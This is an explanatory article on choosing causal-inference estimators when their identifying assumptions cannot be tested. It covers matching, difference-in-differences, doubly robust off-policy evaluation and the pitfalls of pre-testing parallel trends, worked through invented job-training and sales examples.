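# Choosing an evaluation method when its assumptions cannot be checked

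## Why the data may not show which assumption is false

Programme evaluation is the part of statistics and economics that studies what a programme, a medical treatment or a decision rule does to the people it reaches. The effect is the difference between what happened under the programme and what would have happened without it. An evaluator can observe only the first, so every evaluation method relies on an assumption about the second. Methods that use different assumptions often give different answers, and collecting more data of the same kind may not show which answer is right.

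Job training is the standard example. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme offered Americans with very poor job prospects up to twelve months of training and then tried to place them with outside employers. Its operators ran a randomised trial in which chance decided who got a place, so the earnings of those who missed out are a fair guide to what the trainees would have earned without one. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and found that the statistical methods of the day mostly failed to reproduce the trial's result.

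*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that male trainees earned about 3,000 dollars on average in 1975, while men in the two surveys earned about 14,000 and 19,000. For the subset of trainees that most later studies use, simply subtracting the survey men's 1978 earnings from the trainees' suggests that the programme reduced annual earnings by 8,497 dollars with one survey and 15,204 with the other. In the trial, the estimated effect for the same trainees was a gain of 1,794 dollars.

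### What the evaluator wants to know

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Each person has two possible earnings figures for the period after the programme, $Y_1(1)$ with training and $Y_1(0)$ without. The subscript marks the period (1 is after the programme, 0 just before it) and the number in brackets marks whether the person trains. Write $W=1$ for people who took part and $W=0$ for everyone else. One person's effect is the difference between the two figures, and no one ever sees both. The average over participants is the average treatment effect on the treated:

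$$\theta = E[\,Y_1(1)-Y_1(0)\mid W=1\,]$$

This is the estimand, the quantity the evaluator wants to learn. One part of it can be estimated from participants' earnings after the programme, which are in the data. The other part, $E[Y_1(0)\mid W=1]$, is the average participants would have earned without training, and those earnings are not observed for any participant.

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of the estimand. Its bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many imagined repetitions of the study. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between estimate and truth, combines the two:

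$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A larger sample reduces variance but not necessarily bias, which can remain if an identifying assumption is false. Identifying assumptions are claims about the world that must hold for the data to determine the estimand, however large the sample. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, call such assumptions "by their nature untestable" and say that a convincing case for them needs strong knowledge of the field. When an assumption that a method relies on is false, the method is misspecified.

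Imbens and Xu distinguish the effect of the training from the difference between the trainees' average earnings and those of survey men with the same recorded characteristics. A large enough sample gives a precise estimate of this difference, but the difference equals the effect only if an identifying assumption holds. If the assumption fails, even a very precise estimate of the difference may be of little interest.

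### Three uses of past earnings

Trainees earned less than others before the training, so an obvious remedy is to adjust for past earnings, which can be done in at least three ways. In the invented figures below, everyone earned either 2,000 or 10,000 dollars in 1974. Most trainees were low earners, and most of the comparison group were high earners.

| 1974 earnings | Group | Share of its group | 1975 earnings | 1978 earnings |
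|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Trainees | 75% | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 2,000 | Comparison | 25% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | Trainees | 25% | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | Comparison | 75% | 10,000 | 11,000 |

**Matching** compares trainees with people who had the same earnings at some earlier date. Write $Y_{-s}$ for earnings $s$ periods before the base period, here those of 1974. In the notation of Park and Sasaki (2026), in *Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs*, the matching formula is

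$$\theta^{M} = E[Y_1\mid W=1] - E\big[\,E[Y_1\mid W=0,\,Y_{-s}]\;\big|\;W=1\,\big]$$

In both halves of the table, trainees earned 1,000 dollars more in 1978 than comparison people with the same 1974 earnings, so the matching estimate of the effect is 1,000 dollars. This estimate is correct if, among people with equal past earnings, taking part is independent of what they would have earned without training ($Y_1(0)\perp W\mid Y_{-s}$). This assumption is usually called unconfoundedness or ignorability. Matching also needs overlap, meaning that for every trainee the comparison group includes people with the same past earnings.

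**Difference-in-differences (DID)** leaves the levels alone and compares growth. With $G=Y_1-Y_0$ for the change in a person's earnings from just before the programme to after it, the formula is

$$\theta^{DID} = E[G\mid W=1] - E[G\mid W=0]$$

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) derive it in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* by calculating the missing average from two observed quantities. The first is the trainees' average before the programme, which is 3,750 dollars in the table. The second is the comparison group's growth from 8,250 to 9,750 dollars, or 1,500. On this calculation, the trainees would have averaged 5,250 dollars without training. They actually averaged 8,250, so the effect is 3,000 dollars.

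The second step, called parallel trends, is the one that needs defending. It assumes that without the programme, average earnings in the two groups would have grown by the same amount. Trainees may differ from others in ways that lower their earnings by a constant amount every year, but not in ways that alter their earnings growth. DID also assumes no anticipation. If applicants cut their working hours in 1975 to qualify, the programme has already changed the baseline from which the evaluator measures growth.

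**Matched DID** does both things, comparing growth among people with the same earlier earnings. Its formula is the one for matching with growth in place of the level:

$$\theta^{DIDM} = E[G\mid W=1] - E\big[\,E[G\mid W=0,\,Y_{-s}]\;\big|\;W=1\,\big]$$

At each level of 1974 earnings, trainees' pay grew by 2,000 dollars more than the comparison group's, so the matched DID estimate is 2,000 dollars. Matched DID assumes parallel trends within each level of past earnings. The matching year has to be earlier than the base year, because if the evaluator matches on 1975 earnings and also measures growth from 1975, the 1975 terms cancel and matched DID becomes plain matching.

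So the same table yields effects of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 dollars, depending on the method. Park and Sasaki give general conditions under which the estimates fall in this order. Researchers often face this choice of method. In a census of *American Economic Review* articles from 2020 to 2024, Park and Sasaki counted 77 that used panel data, meaning repeated observations on the same units, to estimate a causal effect. About 70 per cent used some form of DID, a third used matching or a close relative, and just over a tenth used the hybrid. More than a quarter used more than one of these.

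### Why none of the assumptions implies another

It would help if one assumption were weaker than the others, since a cautious evaluator could then always prefer the method that asks least. The formulas make this look possible. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, compare DID with a straight-line regression that adjusts for earnings in the preceding period, a simple relative of matching. With bars for group averages, the regression estimate is

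$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y_{1,\text{after}}-\bar Y_{0,\text{after}}) - \hat\beta\,(\bar Y_{1,\text{before}}-\bar Y_{0,\text{before}})$$

where the first subscript is 1 for participants and 0 for others, and $\hat\beta$ measures how strongly past earnings predict later ones. DID is the same expression with $\hat\beta$ fixed at 1. Regression therefore looks like the general method and DID like a special case of it. That is true of the arithmetic in this linear version but not of the assumptions, which are claims about different features of the world.

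Matching relies on an assumption about earnings levels, while the two DID methods rely on assumptions about earnings growth. Suppose trainees had a bad year just before enrolling and would have recovered fully by 1978 without training. Their untrained earnings in 1978 would have matched those of people with the same 1974 earnings, as matching requires. But their earnings would have grown faster from the low 1975 base, and both DID methods would count that recovery as an effect of the training. Matching can also be the method that fails, as in a case from Park and Sasaki where a union has negotiated a permanent wage premium for people who enrol at the training centre. Earnings growth is the same for everyone with equal past earnings, so matched DID is right, but matching is biased because the premium raises trainees' earnings levels.

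Plain DID and matched DID can give different results when the groups differ in past earnings. Low earners' pay tends to catch up. If trainees are mostly low earners, their average pay would have grown faster than the comparison group's even without training, and even if pay grew equally in both groups at each level of past earnings. In that case matched DID is right and plain DID is wrong. Plain DID can also be right and matched DID wrong, if the groups' trends differ at each level of past earnings but the differences cancel in the average. Such cancellation would often be a coincidence, but it is logically possible.

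Parallel trends also depends on the unit of measurement. If one group would have gone from 4,000 to 6,000 dollars and the other from 10,000 to 12,000, their trends are parallel in dollars but not in percentages, because the first increase is 50 percent and the second is 20 percent. Ding and Li point out that ignorability does not depend on the unit.

### Off-policy evaluation

The same outcome is missing when we evaluate a rule for making decisions. A website operator might want to know how many clicks a new rule for choosing advertisements would bring in, without trying it on live visitors. A hospital might ask the same about a rule for choosing treatments, where a trial run could hurt someone. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. The rule that produced the data is the logging policy, $\pi_0$, and the rule being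 evaluated is the target policy, $\pi$.

In the basic set-up, each record has a context $x_i$ (what the rule could see), an action $a_i$ (what it chose) and a reward $r_i$ (such as a click or a recovery). The estimand is the target policy's value, $V(\pi)$, which is its average reward over contexts like those in the log. As with training, the log has the reward only for the action taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) sets out the three basic estimators.

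**Inverse propensity scoring (IPS)** reweights the log so that actions appear in the proportions the target policy would have produced:

$$\hat V_{IPS} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

If the logging policy chose an advertisement one time in ten and the target policy would always choose it, IPS counts each such record ten times. IPS requires accurate logging probabilities $\hat\pi_0$. It also requires support, which means the logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. When that chance is small, the weights are huge, and a few records can determine the estimate.

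**The direct method (DM)** fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ of the reward and asks what it predicts for the target policy's choices:

$$\hat V_{DM} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

The direct method has no large weights and usually has much lower variance than importance weighting. However, it requires the reward model to be right for the actions the target policy favours, which may be rare in the log.

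**The doubly robust estimator (DR)** starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \hat V_{DM} + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

It is unbiased if either the logging probabilities or the reward model is correct. Dudík and colleagues also work out what happens when neither is. Let $\Delta$ be the error of the reward model, $\varrho$ the true logging probability divided by the estimated one, and $r^*$ the true expected reward. With averages over the target policy's choices, and a logging policy that stays fixed, the biases are

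$$|E[\Delta]|\ \text{(DM)},\qquad |E[(1-\varrho)\,r^*]|\ \text{(IPS)},\qquad |E[(1-\varrho)\,\Delta]|\ \text{(DR)}$$

The bias of the doubly robust (DR) method is a product of two errors, so it is very small when both errors are small. Suppose the true average reward is 0.5, the reward model is 0.1 too high everywhere, and the true logging probabilities are 0.9 times the estimated ones ($\varrho=0.9$). The direct method is then off by 0.1, IPS by 0.05 and DR by 0.01. But if the true logging probabilities are three times the estimated ones, DR is off by 0.2, twice as much as the direct method, so none of the three is best in every case.

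Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets and hid the outcomes of all actions except one chosen at random, repeating this 500 times. They knew the true answer from the full data. IPS and DR were unbiased, as expected when the logging probabilities are known, and DR had the lower variance. The direct method, which used a linear model, was clearly biased.

A doubly robust estimator protects less than its name can suggest, because both of its chances to be right require the recorded context to contain whatever influenced both the action and the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a medical example, in which the data must capture all the information that clinicians used to choose a treatment. If doctors gave the stronger drug to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, then even a perfect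 model of the recorded data gives the wrong value for a new policy. *DOLCE* (2025) lists this condition, called unconfoundedness, as one of the standard identifying assumptions, along with overlap and consistency (the recorded reward is the one that belongs to the action taken). Mismeasured rewards are a further problem, discussed later.

### What more data would and would not reveal

Disagreement between two estimators can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

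Sometimes no assumption has failed and the evaluator faces only a trade-off between bias and variance. IPS with known probabilities is unbiased but noisy, so practitioners often cap its largest weights, which is called clipping. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) notes that someone then has to choose the cap. Suppose that with 1,000 records the uncapped estimate has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the capped one has a bias of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The MSEs are 0.0100 and 0.0025, so capping is better. With 100,000 records the variances fall a hundredfold but the bias stays the same. The uncapped MSE is then 0.0001 and the capped one is still above 0.0009, so the evaluator should drop the cap.

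Other disagreements arise because an assumption is false in a way that a larger sample would reveal. Fitting a linear reward model to a curved relationship leaves a pattern in the errors, which becomes unmistakable with enough records. Overlap can also be checked. Imbens and Xu estimated each man's probability of being a trainee from his recorded characteristics and plotted the results. In the combined trainee and survey data, many trainees had estimated probabilities outside the comparison group's range. An evaluator who sees this can drop the people without counterparts, but the estimate then applies to fewer trainees.

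Unconfoundedness and parallel trends are different. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the reason in one line of algebra. In the notation used here, unconfoundedness requires

$$P(Y_1(0)\mid W=1,\,Y_{-s}) = P(Y_1(0)\mid W=0,\,Y_{-s})$$

The data include the outcomes of untrained people (the right-hand side), but no sample, however large, includes the outcomes trainees would have had without training (the left-hand side), so the two sides cannot be compared. The parallel trends assumption cannot be checked for the same reason.

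The two worlds below, for example, differ only in what the invented trainees would have earned in 1978 without the training.

| Trainees' 1974 earnings | 1978 earnings, observed | 1978 without training, world A | 1978 without training, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| **True effect** | | **1,000** | **3,000** |

In world A, the trainees had a bad 1975 and would have recovered to the level of people with the same 1974 earnings. Matching is right, and DID gives three times the true effect. In world B, the trainees were on a worse path, and the gap between them and those people would have grown from 1,000 dollars to 2,000. Their earnings would have grown by an average of 1,500 dollars without training, the same as the comparison group's, so DID is right and matching finds only a third of the effect. If they would have earned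 5,000 and 10,000 dollars without training, matched DID is right and the effect is 2,000. Every figure an evaluator could collect is the same in both worlds. The 1975 shortfall of 1,000 dollars is a reason for suspicion, but a temporary dip and the start of a decline look the same in 1975. Ten million more records would make the margins of error tiny but leave the estimates at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 dollars, and at most one of them could be correct.

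*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves a general version of this result by constructing two populations with identical observable data but different average untreated outcomes. The construction changes both the distribution of untreated outcomes and the way people select into treatment, so that the changes cancel in everything observable. Park and Sasaki did something related with simulated worlds fitted to the real training data.

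Running many methods to see whether they agree also does not help much if they all rely on the same assumption. Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern estimators to the trainees and one of the surveys, after dropping people without counterparts, and the results clustered around the trial's estimate of 1,911 dollars for that sample. With the other survey, the estimates were again similar to one another, but all were negative, while the trial's estimate was plus 306 dollars (the margins of error were wide enough to cover the gap). The agreement showed that the methods had measured the same adjusted difference, but not that this difference was the effect of training. Imbens and Xu warn that the first result may have given researchers false confidence.

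An assumption that is untestable with the data at hand may be testable with other data. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes comparing the estimate from an observational study with one from a randomised trial. If unconfoundedness holds in both, the estimates should agree for people with the same characteristics, so a gap points to a hidden confounder. LaLonde made a comparison of this sort. Evaluators can also make the assumption true by design. When a computer chooses each action by a known lottery and records the odds, unrecorded frailty cannot have influenced the choice. But most evaluators turn to matching or DID because they have neither a trial nor a lottery, and an evaluator with a good trial of the right people would usually just report its result.

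## Testing an assumption before relying on it

An evaluator with neither a trial nor a lottery can still check older earnings records, which may show whether the two groups' earnings were already diverging. Many evaluators do this first and use difference-in-differences (DID) only if the groups' earnings seem to have moved in parallel. The check is then a pre-test, a test of an assumption whose result determines which estimator the evaluator uses or whether the analysis goes ahead.

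### How the check works

Besides the two periods that DID uses, the pre-test needs at least one earlier period. In the training example $Y_{-1}$ stands for 1974 earnings and $Y_0$ for 1975 earnings, and the pre-trend is the difference in growth between the groups:

$$\delta_{pre}=E[Y_0-Y_{-1}\mid W=1]-E[Y_0-Y_{-1}\mid W=0]$$

Both averages can be estimated from the data. Parallel trends is about the next period, and requires this quantity to be zero:

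$$\delta_{post}=E[Y_1(0)-Y_0\mid W=1]-E[Y_1(0)-Y_0\mid W=0]$$

The first term of $\delta_{post}$ contains earnings that nobody observes, so the evaluator tests whether $\delta_{pre}$ is zero and hopes that the result also holds for $\delta_{post}$.

With more periods, the evaluator picks a reference period, usually the last one before the programme, and subtracts the gap between the groups in that period from the gap in every other period. The results are called event-study coefficients, and researchers usually plot them in order of time. The evaluator then divides each coefficient from before the programme by its standard error, which measures how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample. A ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone produces one in only about 5 per cent of samples. If none of these early coefficients is significant, the design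 passes the test, and the evaluator reads the later coefficients as effects of the programme.

Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, apply difference-in-differences (DID) to American divorce law. Between 1969 and 1985, many states began to let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. Plain DID gives a small, statistically insignificant effect. In the event-study plot, which uses the year before each state's reform as its reference, divorces rise by about 0.3 per 1,000 people for seven years and later fall below their expected level. If nobody acted in anticipation of the reform, non-zero coefficients before it would suggest that trends were not parallel. Abadie and colleagues call this kind of pre-test "usually a good idea—but not always".

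The event-study plot is harder to read when places adopt a policy in different years. Roth and colleagues warn that in the standard regression, effects after adoption can distort the coefficients for the years before it, so a design may fail the test even though its trends were parallel. Newer methods avoid this problem, but Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, cautions against reading their plots by the old rules of thumb.

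In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals between 2014 and mid-2018, twelve of which he could analyze in detail. All twelve plotted a separate margin of error for each coefficient. Only one reported a joint test of all the pre-treatment coefficients, and none discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

### Small samples can hide large departures

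A design can pass a pre-trend test simply for lack of data, so it matters how large a pre-trend the data can rule out. Suppose a programme has no effect, but trainees' earnings were already rising by 196 dollars per period relative to the comparison group's and continue to do so. The true coefficient is then −196 for the period before the reference period and +196 for the period after it. If both estimates have a standard error of 100 dollars, the early coefficient is significant at the 5% level when its estimate is more than 196 dollars from zero, which happens in half of all samples. By symmetry, the same is true of the later coefficient.

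A departure from parallel trends that the pre-test detects half the time also produces a spurious effect half the time, which is ten times the 5 per cent error rate that the evaluator meant to accept. Roth and colleagues give the general form of this example. They add that the rate is still one half among samples that pass the pre-test if the sampling errors of the two coefficients are independent.

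A significance test rejects its starting hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong. In a drug trial, that hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, so inconclusive evidence counts against the drug. A pre-test starts from the hypothesis that the evaluator's own assumption is true, so the assumption passes when the evidence is inconclusive.

Roth calculated how much this could matter in the twelve papers. For each, he used the paper's standard errors to find the steady drift that the pre-test would detect half the time. In the most extreme case, the bias from such a drift was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time. Even drifts that the pre-test would detect 80 per cent of the time often produced biases about as large as the estimated effect.

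These twelve papers may not be typical. If journals prefer papers without significant pre-trends, published studies will tend to be those whose tests had little chance of detecting a real departure. The calculations also assume that the gap between the groups grows in a straight line. A gap that widens ever faster is harder to detect and biases the estimate more, and the reverse is true of one that levels off. Extra early periods help if the drift is steady, but they help little if recent events determine who gets the treatment. Roth notes that years before 2019 would not be very informative in a study of Covid cases.

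### Passing selects for unlucky samples

The errors in the two coefficients are usually correlated, because the evaluator subtracts the same reference gap from both. Suppose the gap grows by 100 dollars per period and the programme has no effect, so the true coefficients are −100 and +100. If chance makes the measured reference gap 60 dollars too low, the coefficients become −40 and 160, and if it makes the gap 60 dollars too high, they become −160 and 40. An evaluator who keeps only samples with small early coefficients therefore keeps more of those in which the reference gap was measured too low, and these show a larger false effect.

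Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, proves three results about this selection. If trends before the programme really were parallel, the DID estimate has the same average among passing samples as among all samples, and it varies less, so the usual margins of error are wider than necessary. If they were not parallel, the average estimate among samples that pass is

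$$E[\hat\beta_{post}\mid \text{pass}]=\beta_{post}+\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\big(E[\hat\beta_{pre}\mid \text{pass}]-\beta_{pre}\big)$$

Here $\beta_{post}$ is the average estimate over all samples. The bracket is the amount by which passing the test shifts the early coefficients. The factor in front of it, built from the covariances of the estimates, converts this into the shift in the later coefficient. If the treated group has been rising relative to the other group, and all the coefficients have equal variances and the same positive covariance, passing pushes the later estimate further up, which adds to the bias the trend already caused.

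Roth also simulated a million datasets with no programme effect and a steady upward drift of 0.065 per period, about half the standard error.

| Early coefficients checked | Datasets that pass | Average estimate (true effect 0) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.065 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.073 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.136 | 15.4% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 0.278 | 60.8% |

Checking more early periods catches the drift more often, but the few datasets that still pass are more misleading. In the twelve published papers, passing increased the bias in most cases. When the drift had an even chance of being detected, passing added up to 103 per cent to the bias in the first period after treatment and up to 48 per cent to the bias in the average effect.

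Statisticians knew the general problem from model selection, and Roth cites a 2005 paper by Leeb and Pötscher on inference after choosing among many models by how well they fit. An ordinary margin of error is calculated as if the method had been fixed in advance, even though the same data were used to help choose it. Using a test to choose between two estimators can even produce a larger mean squared error than always using either one.

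### Why passing can also lower the error rate

Newer simulations seem to point the other way. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) generated panels in which every unit has its own level, all units share a time trend, and random disturbances can persist from one period to the next. This part of the study covered 45 combinations of settings, with 500 datasets each, and tested all the early coefficients jointly. When the true effect was zero and the treated group drifted away by 0.10 standard deviations per period, 71.7 per cent of all datasets gave a significant effect, compared with 24.9 per cent of those that passed the pre-test.

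The false positive rate was therefore about two thirds lower among datasets that passed, but it was still nearly five times the intended 5 per cent. Ghose Chowdhury attributes the remaining excess to the selection that Roth described. But an undetected drift would produce false positives among passing datasets even without selection.

The drop is consistent with Roth, whose theory allows passing the test to raise or lower bias, depending on how errors in the early and later estimates are related. Ghose Chowdhury's main regression compares the average of all later periods with the average of all earlier ones, so the estimate does not depend heavily on any single reference period. If disturbances persist, a dip that hides an upward drift before treatment can last into the treated periods and pull the estimate back towards zero.

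Sample size may matter too. Ghose Chowdhury does not state the sample size behind the two percentages. If they pool several sizes, the overall rate can fall even though passing makes matters worse within one size, as in these invented figures for 200 flawed analyses:

| Sample size | Analyses | False positives | Analyses that pass | False positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 22 (22%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
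| Large | 100 | 100 (100%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| Both | 200 | 122 (61%) | 81 | 21 (26%) |

In large samples the drift always produces a false effect, but almost all of these analyses fail the pre-test. Nearly all the analyses that pass use small samples, which yield fewer significant results of any kind.

Screening can also improve a literature by reducing the share of flawed designs in it. Suppose half of all designs have parallel trends and pass a pre-trends test 95 per cent of the time, while the other half have trends that drift apart and pass 50 per cent of the time. Flawed designs then make up 34 per cent of those that pass, down from 50 per cent, though each may be more biased than before. In Roth's model of publication, screening on pre-trends can likewise reduce the bias in published work, but it can also increase it.

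Statisticians disagree in the same way about testing model assumptions, for example whether to test data for a normal distribution before using a method that assumes one. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) argues that such assumptions can never be relied upon, so what matters is how well the whole procedure performs, including both the preliminary test and the method chosen after it. It finds the evidence mixed and notes that many researchers advise against testing first, though a 2019 theoretical result by Shamsudheen and Hennig is somewhat more favourable. Testing first makes most sense when the evaluator expects the assumption to hold in some cases and fail in others, and has a good method to use when it fails. Evaluators who doubt parallel trends may have no such method, whereas analysts who doubt a normal distribution can use a test that does not assume one.

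### Parallel before, diverging after

More data would make the pre-test more powerful, but would not help if trends were parallel before the programme and diverged afterwards. In an example that Roth and colleagues repeat from Kahn-Lang and Lang, the average heights of boys and girls move in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. That divergence is not evidence that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, affect height.

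Marx, Tamer and Tang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods*, prove that this can happen systematically when past outcomes influence who gets the treatment. In their model, part of each outcome carries over to the next period and each period adds a new shock. In the notation used here, outcomes without treatment follow

$$Y_0=\gamma Y_{-1}+\alpha+\varepsilon_0,\qquad Y_1(0)=\gamma Y_0+\alpha+\varepsilon_1$$

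where $\gamma$ is the share that carries over, $\alpha$ is a unit's permanent level and the $\varepsilon$ terms are the shocks.

Suppose a firm sends half its sellers on a course, choosing them for high total sales over the past two years, with a small random element. All sellers have the same long-run average sales, half of any deviation from that average carries over to the next year, and the shocks to sales are normally distributed. If annual sales have a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars, the chosen sellers outsell the others by an average of about 2,660 dollars in each of the two years before the course. Without the course, this gap would shrink to about 1,330 dollars the following year.

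The early gaps are equal because the firm gives both years the same weight and sales vary equally in both. The true pre-trend is therefore exactly zero, and even a very large sample would give a test nothing to detect. But many of the chosen sellers had a lucky last year, so their sales would tend to fall back afterwards even without the course. If the course did nothing, the DID estimate would be a 1,330 dollar reduction in sales. A programme that enrols people with poor recent results has the opposite bias, because the DID estimate includes a recovery that would have happened anyway.

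The *pre testing* guide for the did software package warns that trends can also differ before treatment but be parallel afterwards, when DID needs them to be. The invented training figures include such a case. From 1974 to 1975, the trainees' average earnings fell from 4,000 to 3,750 dollars, while the comparison group's rose from 8,000 to 8,250. The pre-trend is −500 dollars, so DID would fail the pre-test in a large sample. Yet DID gives the correct effect in world B, where the trainees were on a worse path. In world A, where they would have recovered, $\delta_{post}$ is plus 2,000 dollars. Projecting the early trend forward and correcting for it would therefore make the DID estimate worse in both worlds.

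### What to do after a rejection

An evaluator whose design fails a test still has to decide what to do. With the training figures, matching and matched DID both remain available, and the failed test gives no reason to prefer either.

Roth and colleagues expect that with enough data nearly every design would fail the test, because trends are rarely exactly parallel. In a very large dataset, a pre-trend of five dollars could be statistically significant, though it would hardly matter for an effect of 1,794 dollars. A small study could pass with a pre-trend a hundred times as large. Journals do not apply the test strictly, since three of the twelve papers Roth examined had at least one significant early coefficient.

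Researchers may also respond to a failure by trying other comparison groups until one passes. In Roth's simulation, a drifting group had a 35 per cent chance of passing four early checks. If a researcher tried five such groups and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass was 89 per cent.

Roth addresses low power by calculating how large a drift the test would probably have detected, and how much passing the test would distort the estimate under that drift. The 2018 paper also derives confidence intervals that correct for this distortion. With four early periods and the simulated drift, their median width is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for the usual intervals. The basic correction removes only the extra bias from passing, not the bias from the trend itself. A second version also removes the bias from a straight-line trend, if the trend would have continued.

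### Putting the burden of proof on the assumption

Equivalence tests reverse the treatment of doubt. The evaluator first chooses a pre-trend $c$ that would be too large to accept, then starts from the hypothesis that the true one is at least that large. In the version by Dette and Schumann that Roth and colleagues describe, the starting hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \max_{r<0}|\beta_r|\ge c$$

where $\beta_r$ is the true coefficient for period $r$ before the treatment. The design passes only if the data are strong evidence against this hypothesis. With a single early coefficient and a 5 per cent error rate, that means the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors must lie entirely between $-c$ and $c$. The table compares the two tests for an estimated pre-trend of 50 dollars and a limit of 150.

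| Standard error | Ordinary pre-test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Passes | Fails |
| 40 | Passes | Passes |
| 20 | Fails | Passes |

With the ordinary test, the least precise study passes and the most precise one fails. The equivalence test gives the more sensible result in both cases, but someone has to choose and defend $c$. Roth and colleagues add that passing does not guarantee a valid confidence interval for the effect, that the selection problem remains, and that an evaluator whose design fails still does not know what to do next. The test would not help with the sellers either, because their true pre-trend is zero and they would pass for any $c$ with enough data.

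### An interval that stays valid after the test

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, address the validity of the interval directly. They measure how much the gap between the groups changes from one period to the next without treatment, and summarise the changes as a severity $S$, which can be their average size or the largest of them. The evaluator also sets a limit $M$. The method replaces parallel trends with what they call the conditional extrapolation assumption:

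$$\text{if } S_{pre}\le M,\ \text{then } S_{post}\le S_{pre}$$

If early departures are within the limit, later ones are no worse than the early ones. Otherwise, later departures could be of any size, and the evaluator should not use DID. The pre-test therefore helps the evaluator decide whether to use DID. It would not have this role under exact parallel trends, which make early periods irrelevant, or under an assumption that later departures never exceed earlier ones, which would let the evaluator go ahead without a test.

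The evaluator stops if the estimated severity reaches $M$, and otherwise reports

$$\hat\tau\ \pm\ \Big(\kappa\,\hat S_{pre}+\frac{f}{\sqrt n}\Big)$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the DID estimate and $n$ the sample size. The first term in the bracket allows for bias, with $\kappa$ equal to 1 when there is one period after treatment and larger when there are more. The second allows for sampling error in both the effect and the severity. Suppose there is one later period, the estimated severity is 50 dollars, and the effect and the early departure have independent errors with standard errors of 100. The 95 per cent interval then extends 366 dollars either side of the estimate, compared with 196 for the usual one.

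If the true severity is well below $M$, then in large samples this interval contains the true effect at least 95 per cent of the time among samples that pass. Almost every large sample passes in that case, so keeping only those that pass makes little difference. The guarantee does not cover a true severity very close to $M$, which Mikhaeil and Harshaw call the biggest drawback of the method. An ordinary pre-test in effect sets $M$ at zero, where small departures are always hard to tell from none.

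The method was tried on a 2009 Vietnamese pilot programme that abolished elected district councils in some places. Early trends were almost parallel for educational and cultural programmes and slightly different for tap water. Both outcomes passed the test, with intervals that were wider than usual and included zero. For agricultural support centres, the early trends were so different that the method gave no estimate.

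Mikhaeil and Harshaw do not think their assumption is easier to verify than parallel trends, since it also concerns what the treated group would have done without treatment. An evaluator also has to choose $M$ from knowledge of the subject. In the sellers example, the early severity is zero, so the assumption requires the later severity to be zero as well, but it is 1,330 dollars. With enough data, the sellers would pass the test, and the interval would be narrow and exclude the true value. Bounds that limit later departures to a multiple of earlier ones would fail for the same reason. To foresee the problem, an evaluator would have to know that the firm chose people based on their recent sales.

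## Letting the data select the estimator

A pre-test examines one assumption. An evaluator with several estimators might prefer to pick the one with the smallest error on the data at hand. Analysts often choose between prediction models this way, using cross-validation. They fit each model to part of the data, predict the rest, and keep the model whose predictions are closest to the actual outcomes.

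### Why ordinary cross-validation does not carry over

Cross-validation works for prediction because each held-out record contains the outcome being predicted. An analyst can compare a model's forecast of a survey man's 1978 earnings with what he earned. But no held-out record contains what a trainee would have earned without training, so the model that best predicts the survey men's earnings could still be wrong about the trainees.

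Off-policy evaluation (OPE) has the same problem. The evaluator would like the estimator with the smallest mean squared error (MSE), but calculating the MSE requires the policy's true value $V(\pi)$, which is what the evaluator is trying to learn. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020) write in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* that estimating a method's error "is itself an off-policy evaluation problem". The evaluator can estimate the variance from the spread of the records, so the difficulty is in estimating the bias.

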